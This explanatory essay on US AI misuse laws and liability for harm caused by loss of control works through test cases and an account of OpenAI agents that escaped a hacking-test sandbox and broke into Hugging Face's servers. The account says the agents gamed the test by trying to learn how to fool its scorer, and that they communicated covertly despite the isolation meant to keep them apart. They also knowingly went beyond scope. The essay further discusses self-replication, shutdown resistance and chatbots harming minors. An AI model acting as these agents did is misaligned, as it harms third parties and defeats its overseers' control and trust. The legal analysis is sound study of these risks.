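# AI misuse laws and harm caused by loss of control

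## Misuse, loss of control, and what an offense is made of

AI misuse laws are the rules that governments apply to people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to harm others, for instance by faking a voice or an intimate image, cheating a bank customer, breaking into a computer or working on a weapon. Legislatures wrote some of these rules with AI in mind, but others are much older laws on fraud, hacking and weapons that apply whatever tool the offender uses. In the United States, most criminal law is state law, and Congress adds federal offenses where the Constitution allows. Most of the rules punish people who meant to do wrong, and most protect an identifiable victim.

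AI systems can also cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026, for example, AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents belonged to the developer OpenAI. Researchers also worry about systems that nobody could stop once they had started. Lawyers disagree about whether any existing offense or duty covers such harm, and much of the disagreement is about the separate facts that a prosecutor or plaintiff must prove.

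### Misuse, unauthorized acts and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose by using an AI system, even if the system does most of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, makes a similar distinction. It classifies cyberattacks, criminal content and help with biological weapons as malicious use, and unreliable behavior and loss of control as malfunctions.

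An unauthorized autonomous act is a harmful act by an AI system that nobody asked for, committed while its operator can still stop it. The operator is the person or company that runs the system on a task, and the developer is the company that trained the model. The two may be the same. Agents act directly on the world, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Even so, the operator started the run, can read the logs and can end the process.

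Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside the authority of those responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Most researchers define the term more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and it separates such scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in ways its makers did not want. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, compared existing definitions and found no agreed one; the few legal texts that use the term also differ. It proposes three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers events that cause some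 harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control means an outcome as severe and permanent as human extinction. Liability law is no help in the strict case because no courts would remain to apply it, so the bounded case is the one a legislature can usefully plan for.

The lower bar suits legal questions because a court always asks about a particular defendant. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can lose it while another keeps it. For example, a developer may be unable to reach a runaway system that a data-center owner could still unplug. The developer, who is the likely defendant, has then lost control even though humanity has not.

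In law, the difference between an unauthorized act and loss of control lies in who could have intervened. If an operator is still in charge, a court can ask what that operator knew at each moment and why the agent kept running. Once control is lost, there may be nobody who could have intervened, and the court has to examine earlier decisions to train, test or release the system. Someone may be culpable for those decisions even if nobody was in control when the harm occurred. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, includes a deliberate human choice to release a highly autonomous system among the routes to loss of control.

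### What a prosecutor must prove

Criminal law breaks an offense into elements, the separate facts that the prosecution must prove. The US Congressional Research Service's guide *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) illustrates this with the killing of a federal official. Squeezing the trigger is the act, the victim's status as a federal official is a circumstance, and the death is the result. The prosecutor must also prove that the act caused the death and that the defendant had the state of mind the offense requires, called mens rea.

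Homicide, personal injury and property destruction are result offenses because their elements include a result, which not every offense requires. Fraud is a conduct offense because the law defines it by what the offender does, so a scheme to defraud can be criminal even if no money moves. Hacking offenses are mostly conduct offenses too, although one federal provision requires damage to a computer.

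A crime requires an act by someone the law treats as a person. Lawyers commonly consult the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template first produced in 1962 for American jurisdictions revising their criminal law. Under the Code, an act is a bodily movement, and a "person" is a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or an unincorporated association, so software is not a person. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) see a paradox in systems that act with great independence yet lack legal personhood, because the doctrines of act and mens rea developed around human beings. A prosecutor who wants to convict someone over what an AI system did must therefore show that a person or company committed the act by building, starting or releasing the system, or by failing to stop it.

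Failing to stop an AI system that is causing harm is an omission. Under the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, an omission can create liability only if the law imposes a duty to act and the defendant was "physically capable" of the missing act. An operator who watches an agent work through a stranger's server and could stop it may therefore be liable if such a duty existed. A developer whose system runs on machines it cannot reach can no longer stop the system, so a prosecution has to rest on the developer's earlier acts or earlier failures, such as leaving out a means of shutdown.

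The next element is the state of mind. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) opens with the Supreme Court's description of crime as the concurrence of "an evil-meaning mind with an evil-doing hand". Federal law has no uniform set of mental states, and federal courts sometimes borrow from the Model Penal Code, which has four. The table pairs the Code's definitions with the paper's example, in which fans leave a baseball game for a rooftop restaurant above a crowd.

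| State of mind | What the Code requires | On the rooftop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The conduct or its result is the person's conscious object | A patron throws a glass at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit him |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A patron drops a glass over the crowd, sure that it will hit someone, though that is not the aim |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A patron leaves a glass on the ledge, aware that someone may knock it onto the people below |
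| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A patron leaves a glass on the ledge without thinking of the danger, which a reasonable person would have seen |

The last two rows differ only in the patron's awareness. In both, something other than the patron knocks the glass off the ledge, and the injury is the same. A company that runs an agent without wanting it to hurt anyone is in much the same position, so recklessness and negligence are the levels of fault that matter most for harm nobody intended. Both are harder to prove than the example suggests. Under the American Law Institute's definitions, the defendant's disregard of the risk, or failure to notice it, must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

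Two other rules in the Code bear on AI. Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies an offense that requires a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge has also proved recklessness. If a statute does not specify a mental state, recklessness is enough. Strict liability falls outside this ranking and does not depend on intent or carelessness. Criminal law limits it to a small group of offenses, generally ones that involve dangerous items such as explosives and toxic substances. The Congressional Research Service explains that people who handle such items should expect regulation.

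### What a plaintiff must prove

Civil liability for harm falls mostly under tort law, which lets an injured person sue for compensation. The usual claim is negligence, which has four elements: a duty of care owed to the plaintiff, a breach of that duty, an injury that the law recognizes, and proof that the breach caused it. The Congressional Research Service (2019) gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and kills someone. Drivers owe other road users reasonable care, and this driver breached that duty. To prove causation, the plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach.

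Civil negligence doesn't require a gross deviation from reasonable care, and the plaintiff has a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor. But courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over pure economic loss, such as lost revenue, than claims over physical injury or damaged property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). They may therefore be less willing to hear a claim over a break-in that copies files and leaves a large cleanup bill.

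The duty, like the criminal act, has to belong to someone. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (2026), University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil points out that AI systems are not legal persons and owe no tort duties. An employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job, but that rule doesn't apply when software causes the harm, so the plaintiff must show that the company or its staff were themselves careless.

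### Four test cases

Case A is misuse. A fraudster clones a man's voice, calls his mother and talks her into sending money. The offender is human and acts with purpose, and the victim is identifiable and has a measurable loss.

Case B is an unauthorized autonomous act. A company gives an agent a lawful task, and the agent breaks into a third party's computer to finish it. Nobody told it to do this or expected it to, and the company can end the run as soon as it notices. The break-in has a victim, and the conduct would be criminal if a person had done it. But no person intended it, and it is uncertain whether anyone was even negligent.

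Case C repeats Case B with one added fact: someone had warned the company that its agents do this, and it ran the task anyway. In the rooftop example, this is the difference between the patron who never thought about the ledge and the patron who did. Lawyers expect the warning to matter. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that the next organization in OpenAI's position will find it harder to plead that it could not have foreseen the consequences. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, makes the same prediction about civil suits in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, but he doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur.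 Under the Model Penal Code, that is close to knowledge. Recklessness requires only conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a warned company is easier to hold criminally liable than Calo's remark implies, at least where recklessness is enough for the offense.

Case D is a hypothetical loss of control. With nobody directing it, a system copies itself to machines that its developer does not control and causes deaths months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and it reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is. By August 2026, the *Singapore Consensus* cited a growing body of experiments on autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, and it treats both behaviors as precursors to loss of control.

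Case D makes every element of an offense harder to establish. The only human acts took place long before the deaths, and a prosecutor must trace the deaths back to them through months of machine activity. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the guilty state of mind must exist at the time of the act. What the developer's staff knew when they trained the system or set it running therefore matters much more than what they learned after it escaped. The people who die are identifiable victims, but for months before the first death there is a danger and no victim.

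Weil adds a reason to keep Cases B and D apart. Suppose the law did treat AI systems as owing tort duties. A nightclub is liable when its bouncer injures a customer by using too much force at the door, but not when he walks off the job to attack a romantic rival. An agent that breaks into a computer to complete its assigned task resembles the bouncer at the door. A system that pursues a goal it picked up in training, against its developer's wishes, resembles the bouncer who left, and the developer would probably escape liability. If the system in Case D had such a goal, the rule would make companies liable for the lesser harm but not the greater one.

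### The claim in numbered steps

The argument that loss of control falls outside the law runs as follows.

1. Misuse laws apply only where there is a culpable human.
2. They apply only where there is a victim.
3. In loss of control the culpable human, the victim, or both may be missing.
4. Therefore no existing offense or duty applies to harm caused by loss of control.

Darryl Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, comes close to this when he writes of the Hugging Face break-in that "no criminal offense squarely fits the conduct". His reason is the first premise, that corporate criminal liability in both the United States and England requires a human actor with a guilty mind. But neither he nor Weil holds the full conclusion. Slabe accepts that civil law has a part to play, and Weil thinks negligence is hard to prove but not unavailable.

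The argument is also open to two objections. First, premise 3 is qualified by "may", so it supports a conclusion only about cases where a human or a victim is in fact missing. Second, premises 1 and 2 describe misuse laws, but the conclusion covers all offenses and duties, including general ones such as reckless homicide and a motorist's duty of care. The argument therefore needs an unstated premise that no such general law covers the cases that misuse laws miss.

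The section on deepfake, fraud and weapons laws is the first to test premises 1 and 2 against actual statutes. Hacking law, where Cases B and C belong, is a further test of premise 1. The section on criminal liability without intent covers the human half of premise 3, including whether a reckless executive or company can be the culpable party that Case D seems to lack. Harm without an identifiable victim is relevant to premise 2 and the other half of premise 3. The sections on civil liability and on laws that already name loss of control test the conclusion itself, because a single offense or duty that fits Case D is enough to refute it.

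## What deepfake, fraud and weapons laws require

The United States has no federal law governing AI systems or the companies that develop them, as NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September. Congress has instead passed laws against particular harms. A recent statute covers sexual deepfakes, which are images that software has made or altered to look real, and older statutes cover fraud and weapons. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated on August 3, listed dozens of pending AI bills and only one enacted law, the deepfake statute.

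### Sexual deepfakes

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* took effect on May 19, 2025. It created a crime for people who post intimate pictures without consent and a separate duty for websites that carry them.

The crime applies to "any person" who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery of an identifiable individual. A digital forgery is an intimate picture, made or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. If the picture shows an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the adult did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed the same thing in public, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If it shows a minor, the publisher must have intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to sexually arouse someone. The maximum sentence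 is two years in prison for a picture of an adult and three for a picture of a minor.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's adult offense is headed "Intentional Disclosure", but it does not require an intent to harm if the publication causes actual harm, including psychological, financial or reputational harm. Someone who posts a forgery as a joke may therefore be guilty if the person in it suffers such harm. But they must still have published it knowingly. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish", so a court might decide that sending a picture to one other person is not publishing it. If the court found the word ambiguous, it might apply the rule of lenity, under which doubts about a criminal statute's breadth favor the defendant. The Act punishes publishing a forgery or threatening to, but not making one. A company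 whose image generator made the picture at a user's request could argue that the user was the publisher.

If an AI agent that runs a company's social media account posts such a forgery without being asked, the image still shows an identifiable victim and causes harm. But no person knowingly published it, so an element of the crime is missing.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly carry their users' content, or that regularly host intimate pictures published without consent, have had to offer a way to request the removal of such pictures. The person in the picture, or a representative, sends a signed notice that locates the picture and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces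 this duty, and a platform that fails to "reasonably comply" is liable even if it intended no harm.

This duty applies no matter who or what posted the picture. In the example of the agent, the platform would have to remove the forgery even though nobody had committed the crime. Premise 1, that misuse laws apply only where there is a culpable human, is therefore too broad as a description of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Premise 2 fits the duty exactly, since the duty arises only when a victim complains. The duty's scope is uncertain, however, because the removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal provisions treat those and digital forgeries separately. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court could infer that platforms need only remove authentic pictures, although the Act's definition of a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction suggests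 that the duty covers forgeries too.

### Fraud

The fraudster in Case A, who clones a man's voice to get money from his mother, commits wire fraud, which Congress made a crime in 1952. The U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television* (2021) applies to anyone who devises or intends to devise a scheme to defraud and "transmits or causes to be transmitted" writings, signals, pictures or sounds by wire to carry it out. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a financial institution. A cloned voice on a telephone line is a sound sent by wire, and the law does not require the voice to be the offender's own.

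The words "causes to be transmitted" could also describe a company whose agent sends false messages that no employee wrote. For example, an agent told to negotiate with suppliers might invent a rival offer to get a lower price. The company caused the messages, but nobody there devised a scheme to defraud or had the purpose of carrying one out. Without such a scheme and purpose there is no wire fraud, however careless the company was. If managers learned that the agent was making money by lying and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that they had adopted the scheme.

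In March 2026, Senators Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester introduced a bill aimed specifically at AI impersonation. The U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) would make it a crime to pose as someone else in a realistic computer-generated picture or recording "with intent to defraud a person" of money or another thing of value. The person impersonated may be imaginary, such as an invented bank officer, but the target of the fraud must be real. The maximum sentence would be three years, far below the limit for wire fraud, which already covers most of the same conduct. The bill would mainly add jurisdiction over offenders abroad, cooperation with foreign police, a working group on detecting impersonations, and a civil prohibition that the FTC would enforce.

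The civil prohibition repeats the words "with intent to defraud". Congress could have left them out, because the FTC does not ordinarily have to prove intent in a deception case. The press release from the House sponsor, Rep. Buchanan, is also written with a human wrongdoer in mind. Its headline is "If You Use AI To Defraud Americans, You Will Be Prosecuted". In August, Steptoe still listed the bill's status as introduced.

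### Weapons

Weapons laws do not require a victim. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), section 175 of title 18, applies to anyone who "knowingly develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains, or possesses" a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". It also covers attempts, threats and conspiracies, and it allows a sentence of life in prison. Someone who grows anthrax for an attack is guilty before anyone is harmed, so Premise 2 is false for this offense.

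Guilt under section 175 depends mainly on the person's state of mind. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, an online edition of the code with plain-language summaries, explains that "for use as a weapon" covers handling an agent for anything other than prevention, protection, legitimate research or another peaceful use. A prosecutor therefore does not have to prove a plan to attack a particular target. A lesser offense, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. For both offenses, the person must know what they have. Laboratory work for a vaccine may look much like work for a weapon, and in the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which created the main offense, the U.S. Congress stated that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research.

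Section 842(p) of title 18, enacted in 1999, covers instructions rather than materials. It applies to anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information on the subject by any means. To be guilty, the person must either intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and a person can be convicted even if nobody builds the device.

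The developer of a chatbot that explains detonators to someone planning an attack arguably distributes the information, but it lacks the required mental state because it neither intends a bombing nor knows what the user has in mind. The result could differ if an employee had read the conversation, understood the plan and left the account open. A legislature could not easily drop the mental-state requirement, because chemistry textbooks and demolition courses teach some of the same material, and often only the teacher's purpose separates a lawful lesson from a crime.

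### Sex trafficking and the carve-out for websites

Section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from much of the liability for what their users post. In 2018, Congress narrowed that protection for one harm, sex trafficking, with a law usually called FOSTA-SESTA, after the House and Senate bills it combined.

FOSTA-SESTA made it a federal crime, under section 2421A of title 18, to own, manage or operate an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison. It rises to 25 if the defendant promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or acts in reckless disregard of the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Even when recklessness raises the maximum, the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution must still be proved.

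FOSTA-SESTA also lets trafficking victims sue, and states prosecute, despite Section 230. The underlying conduct must violate the federal ban on sex trafficking or, in state prosecutions, either that ban or the new offense. The federal ban covers recruiting, transporting or otherwise exploiting another person for commercial sex by force, fraud or coercion, or while that person is a minor. FOSTA-SESTA added that a business takes part in a trafficking venture only by "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" it. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), a federal appeals court held that victims suing a website must show that the website's own conduct, not just its users' conduct, violated the trafficking ban.

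The carve-out thus depends on an earlier crime in which one person trafficked another, and the website is liable for knowingly helping the trafficker. An AI version would make a developer liable for knowingly helping a user commit a listed crime. It would not cover harm that a system caused without a user, because there would be no crime for the developer to have helped.

### The elements side by side

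The table lists the main offenses and the removal duty. In federal statutes, "person" and "whoever" normally include companies as well as humans.

| Law | Who is liable | Act | State of mind | Whom it protects | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime (forgeries) | Any person | Publishing an intimate forgery online | Knowing publication; for adults also intent to harm or actual harm, for minors intent to degrade or arouse | The identifiable person shown | 2 years; 3 if a minor |
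| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | A platform for user content | Leaving a picture up more than 48 hours after a valid notice | None | The person shown, who must send the notice | Civil penalties |
| Wire fraud | Whoever | Sending a message by wire, or causing one to be sent | Having devised or intending a scheme to defraud; purpose of executing it | The target of the scheme | 20 years; 30 if a financial institution is affected |
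| AI Fraud Accountability Act (bill) | A person | Posing as a real or imaginary individual in a digital impersonation | Intent to defraud | The person to be defrauded | 3 years |
| Biological weapons, section 175(a) | Whoever | Developing, acquiring or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system | Knowledge, and "for use as a weapon" | No particular person | Life |
| Weapons instruction, section 842(p) | Any person | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon | Intent that it serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends this | No particular person | 20 years |
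| FOSTA-SESTA, crime | Whoever owns, manages or operates an online service | Running the service | Intent to promote or facilitate prostitution | The person prostituted or trafficked | 10 years; 25 if aggravated |

Case A meets every element of wire fraud and would also meet those of the AI Fraud Accountability Act, because the fraudster devised the scheme, sent the sounds and had a real target in mind.

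In Case B, an agent breaks into a third party's computer to finish a lawful task. Most of the laws in the table do not cover that act, because a break-in is not a forged picture, a lesson in bomb-making or a prostitution website. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, is the more natural charge. A better test is a case in which the agent gets in by telephoning an employee in a manager's cloned voice and asking for a password. That call would involve a transmission by wire, a digital impersonation and a real target. A wire fraud charge would still fail, because nobody devised a scheme or had the purpose of executing one. A charge under the bill would fail because the impersonator is software, not a person. It would also fail if the operator were treated as the impersonator, since the operator did not intend to defraud anyone.

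Adding the warning from Case C does not help much either. Even if it made the company reckless, that would not be enough, because the fraud offenses require purpose or intent.

Case D involves deaths, so the weapons laws come closest to covering it. Suppose the runaway system orders genetic material, hires a laboratory through an intermediary and has it produce a dangerous pathogen. Section 175 would cover the pathogen even if nobody could yet identify a victim. But the laboratory's staff believe they are making something harmless, and the developer has never possessed the pathogen or heard of it, so no person "knowingly" did anything on the statute's list. Section 842(p) would not apply either, because nobody taught the staff anything with a crime in mind. Both laws fail to apply because no person has the required knowledge or intent. The lack of an identifiable victim is a smaller obstacle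 than the original argument assumed, at least for weapons.

### The GUARD Act

One pending federal bill departs from much of this pattern and responds to a kind of harm that these statutes don't address. Juliana Montoya was 13 when Character.AI's chatbots drew her into sexual conversations she had not invited, according to chat logs described by NPR. She died by suicide in November 2023, and the company settled her family's lawsuit in January 2026. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over harm from chatbots. In a case like this, no user misuses the system and no employee writes the messages, which makes it close to an unauthorized autonomous act, except that the harm comes from words.

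Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate in May 2026. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would create two offenses. The first is making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically, or gives them sexual material. The second applies the same standard to chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. The maximum penalty would be a fine of $250,000 per offense, with no prison term.

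The drafting avoids the problem that kept the fraud statutes from applying. A prosecutor does not have to show that the chatbot's words were the company's or that the chatbot had a state of mind. The company's act is offering the chatbot to the public. What the chatbot does is a circumstance, like the federal official's status in the killing example, and the company need only be reckless about it. No child has to be injured, but the chatbot must in fact solicit minors in the way the text describes.

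A chatbot's maker also keeps offering it after launch. A company that had no reason to expect the behavior at launch would not be reckless then, but it could become reckless if it received complaints and left the product unchanged. The offense therefore fits the warned company in Case C well.

The bill's other provisions depart further from the old pattern. They would bar minors from AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate a personal relationship, require companies to verify users' ages, and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. A breach would carry a civil penalty of up to $250,000, and the text specifies no mental state for it. Premise 1 would therefore be true of the GUARD Act's two crimes, which require a company to be at least reckless, but not of the Act as a whole.

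Even so, as in the older laws, there must be a culpable person or company, the people at risk must belong to a known group, and the harm must be on a list. An agent that takes open-ended instructions might well meet the bill's broad definition of a chatbot, but the break-in in Case B is not a listed harm. In Case D, the developer may never have made the system publicly available. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test environment, so an offense that requires public release would not have covered them.

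The original bill came much closer to what Case D needs. It applied to anyone who would "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot, and its sexual offense covered a chatbot that merely "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Developing a chatbot in reckless disregard of that risk would have been an endangerment offense, complete before anyone was hurt. The violence offense was not limited to minors. The committee's amendment removed "design" and "develop", required actual behavior instead of a risk, and limited the violence offense to minors, while raising the maximum fine above $100,000. The amended bill also forbids the Attorney General to use the bill's rulemaking power to regulate AI development or deployment beyond the bill's terms.

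The GUARD Act has wide support but has not become law. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but in August Steptoe still listed it as introduced. By then the House had passed a rival package, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbot companies to tell minors that they are talking to a machine and not to a licensed professional. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee had advanced four proposals of its own and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not enact it before its two-year term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy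 Roundup*, 2026). The change of control does not by itself prevent a new version from passing, since the bill's lead co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, is a Democrat.

New York has gone further than the GUARD Act's two crimes. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when the user is a minor. The Indian Express's *How New York's proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) explains that the law defines these as features that generate specified outputs, including claims to be human, flattery, encouragement of self-harm and advice to keep conversations secret. The state attorney general can sue for damages, and a court could shut the chatbot down, according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). The chatbot's output is central to the violation, but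 the victim is still a child talking to a product.

### The case for drafting harm by harm

Legislatures have good reasons to write these laws one harm at a time. People need to know in advance what is criminal, and a narrow statute can make that clear. New York's law shows the difficulty of writing a broader one. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of its categories are broad or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A developer can more easily work out whether its chatbot solicits self-harm than whether it flatters. A general ban on dangerous AI behavior would leave much more to guesswork, and a court applying the rule of lenity might read it narrowly anyway.

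Free speech is another reason misuse laws are narrow. Much of what AI systems produce is text and pictures, and the First Amendment limits what Congress can punish. Narrow elements help protect lawful speech. The TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes forgeries of adults on matters of public concern, and the AI Fraud Accountability Act protects parody, satire and journalism. The Indiana Lawyer's *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes* reported that critics still called the TAKE IT DOWN Act's language too broad and warned of censorship. A general offense for harmful AI output would face a stronger form of this objection. The objection is weaker in Cases B and D, where the harm comes from breaking into computers or killing people rather than from what the system expresses.

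Narrow laws are also easier to pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had what Latham & Watkins, a law firm, calls "widespread bipartisan support". The AI Fraud Accountability Act has the support of Microsoft, the National Consumers League and AARP, which represents older Americans, according to WGMD's *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act*. Companies can easily accept a law against fraudsters because it places little burden on them. When a bill puts duties on the companies themselves, they may want concessions in return for their support. NPR found that the technology industry was heavily involved in shaping many state chatbot bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Easy passage is therefore weaker evidence of good drafting than it first appears.

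In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) recommends "targeted safeguards that address documented harms". She opposes age verification and blanket bans, both of which are in the GUARD Act. She also warns that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that is hard to comply with and protects children poorly. The risk of a patchwork is an argument for narrow drafting but also a drawback of it, because addressing each harm separately takes more laws.

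Her standard of documented harm is sensible for chatbots and children, where the harm has happened and lawmakers can describe it. It would also support a law for Case B, since agents have already broken into a real company's servers. For Case D, lawmakers would have to wait until a system that nobody could stop had killed people. The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so a criminal law passed then could not apply to what the developer had already done.

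## Hacking law and the break-in at Hugging Face

Case B, in which an agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish a lawful task, resembles what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. If a person had done it, the obvious federal charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, which Congress passed in 1986. The Act treats entering a computer and harming it as separate elements and specifies a mental state for each. Whether the Act covers OpenAI, the developer, depends on what its staff asked for and knew, and on which elements a person must have intended.

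### The break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that the test prompts models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI had therefore asked its agents to hack, but only inside the sandbox.

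OpenAI had also lowered the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. It made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and switched off the classifiers that block high-risk cyber activity in its public products. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the models also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review that come with the public versions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells commercially, was also involved.

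Two outside organizations, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, beginning on July 8, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some were unintentionally given impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through the package service, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts it supplied, so their findings depend partly on its cooperation.

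The agents reached the public internet on July 8. Two days later, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left visible online. From July 11 to 13, the agents used such credentials along with software flaws to enter the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine, collected internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and found that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

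OpenAI first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who had more evidence, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They also found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score on OpenAI's own test, and nobody had asked them to enter Hugging Face.

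Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous AI system without naming its source. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on July 19 started the inquiry that revealed its link to the attack on July 20, when staff stopped the tests. California, which has since sued OpenAI, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In both accounts, OpenAI could end the runs once it understood what was happening, so the episode counts as an unauthorized autonomous act rather than a loss of control.

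### What OpenAI knew before the attack

A court would look closely at the weeks before July 8, because staff had already seen agents escape their limits. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through a flaw in the package service | An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet at around this time |
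| June 26–27 | Gained administrator control of the package service | Responders followed an alert to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 6–7 | | Staff reported the flaw to the software's maker, added protections and resumed the hacking tests |
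| July 8 | Reached the internet again | The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19 |

The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The report's admission is strong evidence because OpenAI had no incentive to exaggerate it. But OpenAI also maintains that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant.

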